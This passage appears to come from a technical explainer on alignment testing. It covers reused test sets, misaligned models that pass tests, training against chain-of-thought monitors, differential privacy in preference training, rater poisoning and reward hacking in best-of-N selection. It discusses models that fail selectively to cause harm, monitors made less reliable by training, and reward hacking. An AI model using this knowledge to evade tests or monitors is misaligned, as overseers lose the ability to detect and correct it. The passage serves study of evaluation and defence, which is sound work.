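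Pr[Binomial(M, ½) ≥ n₊].

REUSE adopts the new version only if this chance is very small. How small depends on how many histories of decisions could have led to the comparison. With one proposal per round, the error allowance in round t after p earlier adoptions is

α / (t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p)),

where α is the error allowed for the whole run and C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to place p adoptions in t − 1 rounds. With probability at least 1 − α, every adopted version is then a real improvement on the kind of task in the set. The price is that later improvements have to be larger. For 10,000 tasks, α = 5% and two versions that differ on 10% of tasks, the procedure reliably detects a gain of about 1.0 percentage point in the first round, but needs about 2.2 points in round 50 after three adoptions.

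Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on changes that a language model proposed to a forest-type classifier over 200 rounds. Under existing methods, up to 20.7% of the adopted changes were not real improvements. REUSE reduced this to 0%, and its final classifiers came within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. The experiment did not involve misalignment, but the proof would also cover a misalignment test whose cases are an independent sample of the situations that matter.

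### A class of models that the test misses

Limiting leakage helps only against misaligned models that pass because the test happened to omit the cases on which they misbehave. Other misaligned models may behave well on every case of the kind the test contains. The test would then be invalid for these models. They would also pass on new cases of that kind, so adding cases, adding noise or lowering ε would not help detect them.

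A search can find such a class with very little information. A search that tries up to 20 training methods and stops at the first pass has 21 possible outcomes, including no pass, so its result contains at most 4.4 bits of information. That is far too little to describe 1,000 test cases, but enough to identify which method passed. If that method produces misaligned models that the test misses, every later model trained with it will pass too.

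Using several tests helps if they miss different misaligned models. MacDermott notes that a few independent, decent detectors could be as good as one very good one. If a developer uses two tests like the one in the example and their errors are independent, 90% of the models that pass both are aligned, but the developer has to test about 11 models on average to find one that passes. If both tests miss the same models, the second adds nothing and the share of passing models that are aligned stays near 50%.

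*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides evidence from AI agents that searched for training methods to improve scores on real alignment tests. The paper covers ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They tried their methods on small language models and received scores on three to five benchmarks, but never saw the test examples. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieved 90% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third therefore scored zero, instead of the 60% that an ordinary average would give.

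For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. The agents never saw the questions, so this is more likely because one benchmark captured too little of the failure than because its individual cases had leaked. Even with several benchmarks, the winning score was the best of about 150, so Chen and colleagues warn that it is biased upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high.

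Chen and colleagues used the extra benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tried the chosen ones on larger models and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They treat the conversations as the real test because they had not used them to select anything. In those conversations, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure. This is good evidence that developers can use alignment tests to choose methods without merely fitting the tests, at least for known failures in small models. But an untrained model is a weak comparison, and the result does not show how much misbehaviour remained.

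### Random failures and chosen failures

Even a correct bound on the average misbehaviour rate doesn't show in which situations a model fails. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes in its 2025 research agenda that learning-theory guarantees usually allow a small share of failures and assume they are randomly distributed. For safety, the worst case is a capable model that can choose when to fail.

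Suppose a test shows that a model misbehaves in at most 0.6% of situations, and that serious harm requires three particular actions to go wrong. If failures are random and independent, the chance that all three go wrong is about one in five million. But the same rate allows six failures in every 1,000 actions, so a model that could choose when to fail could cause the harm without exceeding that rate.

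Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, plan for this worst case. They outline how a company might argue that an AI research agent is safe if its training rewards it for winning debates before a human judge. Since they have no good way to tell where the judge's verdicts fail, they assume that every remaining error does as much harm as a single decision can. The total loss over T decisions is then of the order of

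ρk√T + ρfT,

where ρ is the greatest harm from one decision, k is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and f is the error rate that training leaves. The second term is simply the number of errors multiplied by the worst harm.

This is acceptable only if ρ is small. In Buhl and colleagues' scenario, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, and the company resets it after perhaps 12 hours, so that sabotage would take more bad actions than the error rate allows in that time. They say the argument fails where a single action could be catastrophic. They have some hope that people make fewer mistakes about the most serious errors, which would make the remaining failures less serious, but they offer no evidence for this yet.

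### Whether to train on the signal anyway

Developers already train on one sign of alignment, which is whether a model's answers look good to a human or AI judge. People disagree about how far to extend this training to the reasoning a model writes before it answers (its chain of thought, or CoT) and to measurements of its internal activity. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects the main positions.

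Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of misaligned thoughts partly favours aligned thoughts, but also favours misaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz would train only on a model's final output, so that the methods for examining how the model reached it stay reliable. John Wentworth objects even to training on outputs, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find. He would instead try to understand a model's internal concepts well enough to write the intended goal into them.

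Neel Nanda replies that all training optimises some stand-in for what developers want. He sees no basic reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internal activity, and wants experiments to determine which signals stay informative after being trained on. Bronson Schoen answers that the important thing is to keep some detector out of training, and worries that companies will use any method that seems to work unless someone has already shown that it does harm. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* itself favours training on some varied signals and reserving others for evaluation. It considers directly editing a model's internals probably intractable.

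Training on a test can make a model more likely to be aligned, but it can also destroy the evidence that a pass provides. Bayes' rule lets us compare these effects. In MacDermott's main example, passing a test that was held out of training multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by nine, so training on the test is worthwhile only if it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%. In the pessimistic example, a pass only doubles the odds, so raising the share from 1% to just over 2% would be enough. This is a reason to train on weak tests and hold back strong ones, provided that the developer can discard models that fail and train new ones. A developer with a single training run has more reason to train on any test that might help.

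Experiments in 2026 found that a held-out check can become less reliable during training even though nobody trained on it. The factor of nine therefore has to be measured again on models like the one under test, including some known to be misaligned.

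## What changes when a model learns from human feedback under differential privacy?

Developers of language models pay people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Training under DP limits how much any one comparison can change the trained model. Most researchers in this area want to protect the privacy of raters and users. The same limit bounds the damage a mistaken or malicious rating can do, which matters for oversight. This is mostly an inference from the definition of DP rather than a claim these researchers make.

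### DP-SGD, one update at a time

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For each training example, the gradient shows how to change every parameter to reduce the error on that example. An unusual example can have a very large gradient, so in ordinary training nothing limits its influence. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, sets a limit in this way:

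1. Draw a random batch of B examples.
2. Calculate each example's gradient gᵢ separately.
3. Clip it. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shorten it to C without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add normal noise with standard deviation σC to the entry for every parameter, and divide by B.
5. Move the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

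With parameters θ and step size η, the update is

θ_new = θ − (η/B) · (Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise).

Adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C, so every update is an instance of the Gaussian mechanism. A program called a privacy accountant adds up the ε of all the updates. Choosing batches at random lowers the total, because an example can't affect an update whose batch doesn't contain it.

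The noise is added to every parameter, so its length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. With a billion parameters and σ = 0.61, its length is about 19,000 times C. After averaging over a batch of 64, the noise is about 300 times as long as the longest clipped gradient. With a batch of 518,000, it is about 4% as long. Private training therefore works best with very large batches or few parameters.

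### Noise at every stage

Learning from human preferences usually has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. Developers then train a reward model on pairs of answers for which a rater has chosen the better one. It usually assumes that

Pr[rater prefers a to b] = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))),

where r is the score, so an answer with a one-point advantage wins 73% of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn high scores without drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly.

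Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply DP to this process, in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They added noise in all three stages and trained each stage on a separate part of the data. If each person contributes to only one part, the whole process has the same ε as a single stage. Adding noise only in the last stage would not have been enough for their proof. If the reward model were trained without noise, every later update would depend on the entire preference dataset, and the privacy accounting could no longer include the reduction in ε from random batches.

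They trained three sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise Reddit posts, and trained the reward model on 179,000 human comparisons. The table gives the average reward for the largest size, as scored by a reward model trained without differential privacy.

| Training | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
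| All three stages | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.49 |

At ε = 1, all three model sizes scored lower after the full process than after fine-tuning alone, so learning from preferences made the models worse. Scores also fell between ε = 2 and ε = 8, even though a larger ε means less noise. Wu and colleagues think they would need to tune the training settings more thoroughly to understand this. They set δ to one divided by the number of records, which is lax by the usual standard, but say that a smaller δ would raise ε only slightly.

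Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, replaced DP-SGD with a private version of AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. With DPO and ε = 3, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 1.88, compared with 1.69 for DP-SGD and 1.87 for AdamW without privacy. These scores are not good evidence that privacy left performance intact. The score at ε = 0, where the model can learn nothing from the data, was higher than at ε = 1 (1.60 against 1.49). The published algorithm also clips the gradient of the whole batch instead of each example's, so one extreme example could determine the entire update. It is hard to see how the model could learn so well with enough noise to hide that example.

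### Noise only in the reward model

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, add noise only while training the reward model and do not use the comparisons afterwards. An unmodified public model then writes several candidate answers to each question, and the reward model is used to select the one with the highest score. This is post-processing, so ε stays the same however many questions users ask. The selection adds no noise, unlike some methods meant to prevent reward hacking.

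Reward models suit DP-SGD better than language models do. Cho and Sun's reward model is a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model. The gradient for a comparison is the difference between the two answers' features, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, so its length has a known maximum. If the clipping threshold C equals that maximum, clipping never changes a gradient. When developers train the language model itself, the gradient is divided by the probability of an answer, so it can become very large for answers to which the model gives a low probability. Clipping then shortens some gradients and not others, which biases the average.

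For n comparisons and d features, Cho and Sun prove that the resulting model falls short of the best possible one by an amount of the order of

d/n + d/(n²ε²).

The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the second is the error added by privacy. With 32,000 comparisons and ε = 0.5, the second is 8,000 times smaller, ignoring constants. The theorem assumes that the comparisons are independent and that a linear function of the features describes what raters want.

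In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, ε = 1 and a strong penalty for drifting from the original model, their method lost 43% of the possible improvement. Private DPO ended up far worse than the original model, with a shortfall 4.8 times the possible improvement. With a weaker penalty, the two methods did about equally well.

Picking among candidate answers can fail when there are too few of them. In one test, a user asked for a chief executive's phone number. The method returned an invented number when it had two or four candidates to choose from, and refused only when it had eight or more.

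### Noise only in the rater's choice

DP-SGD normally hides the whole record, including the question and both answers. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, point out that these texts are often public or machine-written, and that only the rater's choice needs protection. Their method, PrivDPO, exploits the simple effect of reversing a choice. The DPO gradient for one comparison is

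−βψv,

where β is a constant and v is the direction that makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the other. The number ψ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the model still favours the rejected answer. The opposite choice would have given −β(ψ − 1)v, which lies on the same line. The noise therefore has to cover one direction instead of billions. PrivDPO replaces ψ with

- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or
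- ψ − e^ε/(e^ε − 1), otherwise.

At ε = 1, this adds 0.58 to ψ 73% of the time and subtracts 1.58 the rest of the time, so the average is exactly ψ. The opposite choice leads to the same two gradients with the probabilities swapped, so the ratio of the probabilities is e^ε and δ = 0. Randomised response, which at ε = 1 would reverse 27% of the choices before training, does not preserve the average and weakens every preference.

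The guarantee covers one pass through the data, and a second pass would double ε. Supervised fine-tuning only on preferred answers would reveal people's choices, so Jiang and colleagues fine-tune equally on preferred and rejected answers.

Both studies used comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make its models helpful and harmless. The table shows how often each method ranked the rater's preferred answer higher in new comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

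| Study and model | Method | One unit | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 3B | DPO | – | no privacy | 64.8% |
| | PrivDPO | one choice | 1 | 63.6% |
| | PrivDPO | one choice | 0.5 | 59.4% |
| | Randomised response | one choice | 1 | 60.3% |
| | DPO with DP-SGD | whole record | 16 | 55% |
| Cho and Sun, Gemma 2B | Private reward model only | whole record | 1 | 59.4% |
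| | Private reward model and private reinforcement learning | whole record | 1 | 52.9% |
| | DPO with DP-SGD | whole record | 1 | 51.9% |

Protecting only the choice lowers performance by about one percentage point at ε = 1, while protecting the whole record lowers it much more, even with the very weak privacy guarantee of ε = 16. DP-SGD also took six times as long as ordinary DPO and needed more than 80 GB of memory on each processor for a model with 3 billion parameters. PrivDPO doesn't need a separate gradient for each example, and Jiang and colleagues used it on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Cho and Sun's comparison is less clear, because they judged their own method by the reward model's scores and the other two by the probabilities that the trained language model gave to the answers.

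Differential privacy can also apply before this training begins. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) is about generating artificial preference data under DP.

### Private training of a whole language model

These guarantees cover only the preference data, and the model may have memorised other people's data in earlier training. Google therefore trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model, under DP from the start. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training used 2,048 specialised chips and 100,000 updates, each on about 518,000 pieces of text.

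VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to individual pieces of 1,024 tokens. Some documents appeared in the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately, so group privacy gives only ε = 14 for text that occurs seven times. The protection seems better in practice. Google tested about a million passages and found none that VaultGemma had memorised, whereas every earlier Gemma model, including Gemma 3, had memorised some.

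| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, no privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a description) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google concludes that private training today produces models about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Privacy may explain only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older training data and methods.

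In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had these models write encyclopaedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. The figure for GPT-2 was 39.1%, although its training ended before the Wikipedia articles were written. VaultGemma made false claims about what it had failed to learn, rather than leaving it out.

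### What one rating can change

Suppose training without a certain rating has a 1% chance of producing a model that recommends a fraudulent investment. If training satisfies DP with ε = 1 and δ = 0 for each rating, including that rating can raise the chance to at most about 2.7%. This limit holds whatever the rating is, so the developer doesn't need to know which ratings are bad or whether any are.

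This application to oversight is an inference, but it has a precedent in research on data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have used DP to get statistical guarantees against limited poisoning. Theorists have also begun to study privacy and robustness together in preference learning, for example in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025).

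The protection weakens quickly when ratings are coordinated. The table applies group privacy to the same example and shows the highest chance the guarantee allows for the bad outcome.

| Coordinated ratings | ε = 1 per rating | ε = 0.1 per rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 20% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 99% | 1.6% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 2.7% |
| 50 | practically 100% | 99% |

These are worst-case limits, and a real attack might need many more ratings. But at ε = 1, the guarantee barely limits the influence of five raters who work together, or of one rater who supplies five ratings. A developer who worries about a rater with a hidden agenda has to apply the guarantee to all of a rater's ratings together, rather than to each rating separately. For someone who supplies 100 ratings, the simplest way to get ε = 1 is to give each rating ε = 0.01. PrivDPO would then add or subtract about 100 from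 ψ, a number between 0 and 1, so it would need a very large number of comparisons to learn anything.

Sosnin and colleagues offer a different kind of guarantee, which can cover several altered examples at once. At every training step, their method updates a range for each parameter that includes every value training could have reached if someone had changed, added or removed up to a set number of examples. If every model within the final ranges gives the same answer to a question, no tampering within that limit could have changed the answer.

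The same calculation can certify the removal of data, as private training can, and can reduce the noise needed for private predictions. It applies to one dataset and training procedure, whereas DP covers all datasets. It can also fail to certify a model that is safe from tampering, because the ranges may be wider than necessary.

### A bias that all raters share

Suppose that 1,000 raters score answers from 0 to 1, and all of them overrate flattery by 0.2. An honest answer deserves 0.60 and a flattering one 0.50, but the raters give the flattering answer 0.70. As in the survey of 1,000 people, releasing one average at ε = 1 adds Laplace noise of about 0.001. Releasing both averages with a total ε of 1 adds about 0.002 to each, which is far smaller than the flattering answer's false lead of 0.10. A model trained on these scores therefore learns to flatter almost exactly as it would without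 DP.

The noise could hide the bias only if very few raters had it. Fifteen such raters would raise the average by 0.003, which is about the 95% margin of the noise at ε = 1.

Better private methods do not correct a bias that raters share, such as a preference for flattery. PrivDPO's noise averages to zero, so a shared bias has the same expected effect on each update as it would without privacy. Randomised response would weaken the preference for flattery, but it would weaken correct preferences just as much. In Cho and Sun's theorem, the "true" reward is whatever explains the raters' choices. If all the raters like flattery, the true reward is higher for flattering answers, and more data brings the private reward model closer to that reward.

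*PSA* (Goel, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how well a pattern shared by many examples can survive the noise. The researchers collect pairs of good and bad answers and measure how the model's internal activity differs between the two. They clip each difference, average the results and add Gaussian noise once. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activity as it writes steers it towards the good answers, with no further loss of privacy. If they steer several layers of the model, the ε values for the layers add up. They tested seven behaviours, including flattery of the user's opinions, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and report little loss of performance with an ε of around 2. The method works because the differences mostly point in the same direction. If the people who wrote the pairs had all made the same mistake, the vector would presumably preserve that too.

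### Rare but correct feedback

DP limits the influence of every rating equally, whether it comes from a saboteur or from the only person who noticed a real problem. Suppose three of the 1,000 raters spot a dangerous error in an answer and rate the answer 0 instead of 0.8. The average falls by 0.0024, which is within the noise at ε = 1.

An experiment by Ramesh and colleagues suggests the same can happen in a trained language model, although they studied facts rather than ratings. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, in 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 or below, the model did not learn even the facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. The threshold would differ for other datasets,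 since a larger one needs less noise for the same ε.

A developer could have people investigate rare warnings before training. If an investigation confirms an error, the developer can ask many raters to look for it, and their combined ratings will outweigh the noise. But the decision to investigate would depend on individual ratings, so the DP guarantee would not cover what the developer does as a result.

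## Does adding noise to reward scores prevent reward hacking?

A system that always picks the answer with the highest reward score will often pick one whose score overstates its quality. Adding noise to the scores makes this less likely, and the right kind of noise also gives differential privacy to the people whose judgements trained the reward model. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) derives both effects from one formula. But in most of the paper's experiments, a method without any privacy noise did even better, so the protection against reward hacking seems to come from picking the top-scoring answer less consistently, not from privacy.

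### Best-of-N selection

Cho and Sun use their private reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several candidate answers, a method called best-of-N. The language model that writes the N candidates, here called the base model, needs no further training. A larger N makes it more likely that the candidates include a good answer, but also that they include a bad one with a greatly inflated score.

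Suppose the base model gives three kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | Share of the base model's answers | Reward score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 59% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Correct | 40% | 0.8 | 1 |
| Confident but empty | 1% | 1.0 | 0 |

Best-of-N returns a correct answer if the candidates include at least one correct answer and no empty one. This happens with probability 0.99^N − 0.59^N, which is 40% for one candidate, 91% for eight, 53% for 64 and 8% for 256. The average score of the chosen answer keeps rising as N increases.

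In *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, Lambert distinguishes this over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted reward model does worse on new comparisons than on its training data. In over-optimisation, the reward model does no worse on new data, but its scores measure something other than what users want. The theorems that link DP to generalisation therefore don't help here.

Lambert also describes the best-known measurement of the effect, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published in 2023. They treated one large reward model's scores as the truth, trained smaller reward models on its labels and used the smaller models to select answers. As N grew, the selected answers' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the large model levelled off and then fell.

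Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the fall mathematically. Let s be the reward model's root-mean-square error over the base model's answers. If an error affects only one answer in N, it can be as large as s√N without raising this average above s, and best-of-N is likely to come across such an answer. For quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of a target policy by at most

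C/N + s√N.

A policy here means the probability of giving each possible answer. The coverage C measures how far the target is from what the base model already does. If the target is to give only correct answers, and a share p of the base model's answers are correct, then C = 1/p. The first term falls as N grows and the second rises. The best N depends on C and s. These can differ from question to question, and developers rarely know them.

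### Gumbel noise and the softmax

Jain and colleagues call their first method PrivBoN, for private best-of-N. It adds an independent random number to each score and then picks the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x/σ)). With this distribution, the probability of choosing candidate k, whose score is r_k, is exactly

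Pr[choose k] = e^(r_k/σ) / Σ e^(r_j/σ),

where the sum runs over all N candidates. This rule is called a softmax with temperature σ. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the highest score, and at a high temperature it picks almost at random.

Let Δ be the sensitivity, the most that one person's data in the reward model's training set can change any score. With σ = 2Δ/ε, the softmax is the exponential mechanism. Changing one person's data multiplies the numerator by at most e^(Δ/σ) and divides the sum by at most the same factor, so the probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/σ) = e^ε. The candidates come from the base model, which was not trained on the preference data, so they reveal nothing about it. Sampling each answer therefore satisfies ε-DP with δ = 0.

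As N grows, the probability of any answer approaches a fixed limit, proportional to its probability under the base model times e^(r/σ). This is also the policy π that maximises

average score − σ · KL(π ‖ base model).

The KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the base model, and reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes the same penalty. So σ sets both the strength of the privacy guarantee and the strength of this penalty. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) had already shown, in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, that a single answer drawn from a policy with a KL penalty of strength σ satisfies DP with ε = 2Δ/σ, without any added noise.

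In the example with three kinds of answer, a softmax over unlimited candidates returns a correct answer 42% of the time at σ = 0.05, 87% at σ = 0.15 and 63% at σ = 0.5. Adding more candidates no longer pushes this figure towards zero. But empty answers still make up 8% of the replies at σ = 0.15, eight times their share in the base model. Plain best-of-N with eight candidates is correct 91% of the time, which is better than the softmax at any temperature. The advantage of noise is that a developer who doesn't know the right N can't go badly wrong by choosing one that is too large.

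The shape of the noise matters too. If the noise is Gaussian and its size stays fixed, selection becomes greedier as the number of candidates, N, grows, and in the limit it picks the highest-scoring candidate. With 4,096 candidates, it behaves roughly like a softmax with a quarter of the temperature.

### Balancing too much noise against too little

Jain and colleagues bound the loss in quality, compared with the target policy, by adding three parts:

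1. **Too much noise.** The softmax policy gives up some reward score to stay near the base model. Since it maximises the average score minus σ times the KL divergence, the target can beat its average score by at most σ times the target's own divergence. That divergence is at most ln C, so this loss is less than σC.
2. **Too little noise.** The chosen answers tend to be ones with inflated scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, weighting each answer by e^(error/σ) moves the mean error to s²/σ.
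3. **Errors about the target.** The reward model may underrate the answers that the target policy would give, by up to s√C on average. Huang and colleagues proved that, apart from a constant factor, no method that selects by these scores can guarantee a smaller loss than this.

The total is σC + s²/σ + s√C. It is smallest when the first two parts are equal, at σ = s/√C, where it comes to 3s√C. Privacy requires σ to be at least 2Δ/ε. The best σ already meets this requirement if

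ε ≥ 2Δ√C / s.

For an error of s = 0.35, a sensitivity of Δ = 0.1 and a coverage of C = 2, the threshold is ε ≈ 0.8. The table shows what happens if the developer adds exactly the noise each ε requires.

| ε | σ = 2Δ/ε | Loss from too much noise | Loss from too little noise | Total with the fixed 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 0.06 | 4.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.74 |
| 0.81 | 0.247 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.48 |
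| 2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.23 | 1.92 |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 4.90 | 5.44 |

Jain and colleagues describe privacy as free above the threshold, which is true only if the developer keeps σ at its best value instead of reducing it to the minimum that privacy requires. A developer who would accept ε = 8 should still use the best value, σ = 0.247, which also gives the stronger guarantee of ε = 0.81.

The bound is too loose to predict actual quality. If quality ranges from 0 to 1, the loss can't exceed 1 anyway, so a maximum loss of 1.48 adds no information. The theorem also requires a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the range of quality divided by σ. For a range of 5 and σ = 1, Jain and colleagues estimate this number at roughly 10,000 or more.

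### What the Gaussian assumption leaves out

The hacking gap is the average amount by which the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality. With Gumbel noise and normally distributed errors, it approaches s²/σ as the number of candidates grows, which is 0.49 at the best σ in the example. With plain best-of-N, the gap grows without limit. If all the candidates are equally good, it is about 0.50 for eight candidates and 1.28 for 4,096. Jain and colleagues' main text gives the growth rate as s/log N, which looks like a misprint because it would shrink as N grows. Their proof has the square root of log N in the numerator, which matches the s√(2 ln N) growth of the largest of N normal errors.

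True quality can keep rising while the gap grows. The calculation of s²/σ assumes that the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to true quality. Under those two conditions, a higher score never implies a lower expected quality, so plain best-of-N keeps improving as N grows. Jain and colleagues' assumptions don't support their claim that the true quality of plain best-of-N must eventually fall below PrivBoN's. Best-of-N fails when rare answers have very large errors, like the empty answers in the example, and the formula for the threshold doesn't cover that case.

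Jain and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the formula applies only to Gaussian errors. If the errors can have any shape, the loss from too little noise can grow exponentially as σ falls. Huang and colleagues note that, in that case, a KL penalty of any strength can fail to reach the best possible guarantee. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that KL penalties can fail when extreme errors are much more common than under a Gaussian distribution.

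### PrivITP

Huang and colleagues proposed a selection rule that handles such errors better, called InferenceTimePessimism. It multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by

max(0, (r − λ)/β),

where r is the answer's score, β controls how cautious the rule is, and λ is the cutoff that makes the average weight equal to 1. Answers that score below λ get no weight. Above λ, the weight rises in a straight line instead of exponentially, so an extreme score counts for much less than under a softmax. In the example, β = 0.2 gives a cutoff of about 0.32. The rule then returns a correct answer 97% of the time and an empty one 3% of the time. But β still needs tuning, since at β = 0.001 only the empty answers would score above the cutoff.

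Jain and colleagues' second method, PrivITP, is a private version of this rule:

1. The base model writes a batch of candidates. The algorithm calculates λ from their scores and adds Gaussian noise to it. If one person's data can move each score by at most Δ, it can move λ by at most Δ too.
2. The base model writes new candidates. The algorithm takes them one at a time, adds Gaussian noise to each score and accepts the answer with a probability proportional to its weight.
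3. The user receives the first accepted answer. If the algorithm rejects all N, the user receives one more answer from the base model without any selection.

This separates the two jobs that σ does in PrivBoN: β now limits reward hacking, and the noise protects the data. The proof does not assume Gaussian errors, and the number of candidates it needs no longer grows exponentially. With the best β and many candidates, the loss is at most

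3 · √(C · (s² + Rσ)),

where R is the range of quality and σ is the total noise. Noise appears in this bound only as a cost, so PrivITP has no threshold above which privacy is free. For s = 0.35, R = 1 and σ = 0.25, the bound is 1.7 times as large as it would be without noise. In theory the best β is √((s² + Rσ)/C), so a developer who doesn't know C and s has to find it by trial on held-out data. By this formula it should rise with the noise, but in the experiments it hardly changed.

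### Results with 4,096 candidates

Jain and colleagues tested the methods with four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. The main base models were Phi-3-Mini and Gemma-2 2B, and an appendix adds Llama 3.2 3B. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, and MATH-500 (harder mathematics), so an answer's true quality was whether it was correct. The table shows selected results as the change in accuracy from the base model's ordinary answers.

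| Base model and questions | Reward model | Best-of-N | PrivBoN | PrivITP | InferenceTimePessimism, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | Oasst | −5.2% | +0.3% | +0.8% | +0.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini, MMLU | Llama | −12.7% | +1.9% | +2.8% | +4.7% |
| Phi-3-Mini, MMLU | Armo | +8.4% | +3.4% | +5.6% | +8.2% |
| Gemma-2, GSM8K | Llama | +16.7% | +21.5% | +25.7% | +29.7% |
| Gemma-2, MMLU | Armo | +23.2% | +1.1% | +2.5% | +15.7% |
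| Gemma-2, MATH-500 | Llama | +20.5% | +7.5% | +14.0% | +16.6% |

Noise helped most where plain best-of-N made the answers worse, and it often hurt where best-of-N worked well. Across the 36 combinations of base model, reward model and question set, PrivBoN beat plain best-of-N in 15 and PrivITP beat it in 24. InferenceTimePessimism, which adds no noise, beat both private methods in 31. Many of the differences are small compared with their standard errors.

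The comparison also favours the new methods. Jain and colleagues chose σ and β on held-out data but gave plain best-of-N a fixed 4,096 candidates, often well past the point where its accuracy peaked. Plain best-of-N could often do better than these figures suggest if N were tuned in the same way.

The most striking improvement, from −12.7% to +1.9%, may also depend on details of the set-up. Huang and colleagues had tested the same base model and reward model on the same MMLU subjects, with twice as many candidates, and found that plain best-of-N raised accuracy by 25.4%.

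Jain and colleagues found no reward hacking on open-ended requests. They tested the methods on AlpacaEval 2.0, which is a set of general instructions, and used a separate model to judge the answers. Plain best-of-N beat the base model's ordinary answers in 91% to 93% of comparisons, with no decline up to 4,096 candidates. The private methods usually scored two or three points lower.

### Sensitivity and the privacy budget

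The threshold calculation assumed a sensitivity of 0.1, but Jain and colleagues had no such figure for a real reward model. In a neural network, one comparison can affect all the later steps of training, and no simple formula gives how far it can move a score. They therefore set the sensitivity, Δ, to the full range of the reward model's scores, which is safe because no change in the training data can move a score further than that. With scores from 0 to 1 and the other numbers as before, this raises the threshold from 0.81 to 8.1, so the guarantee is weak.

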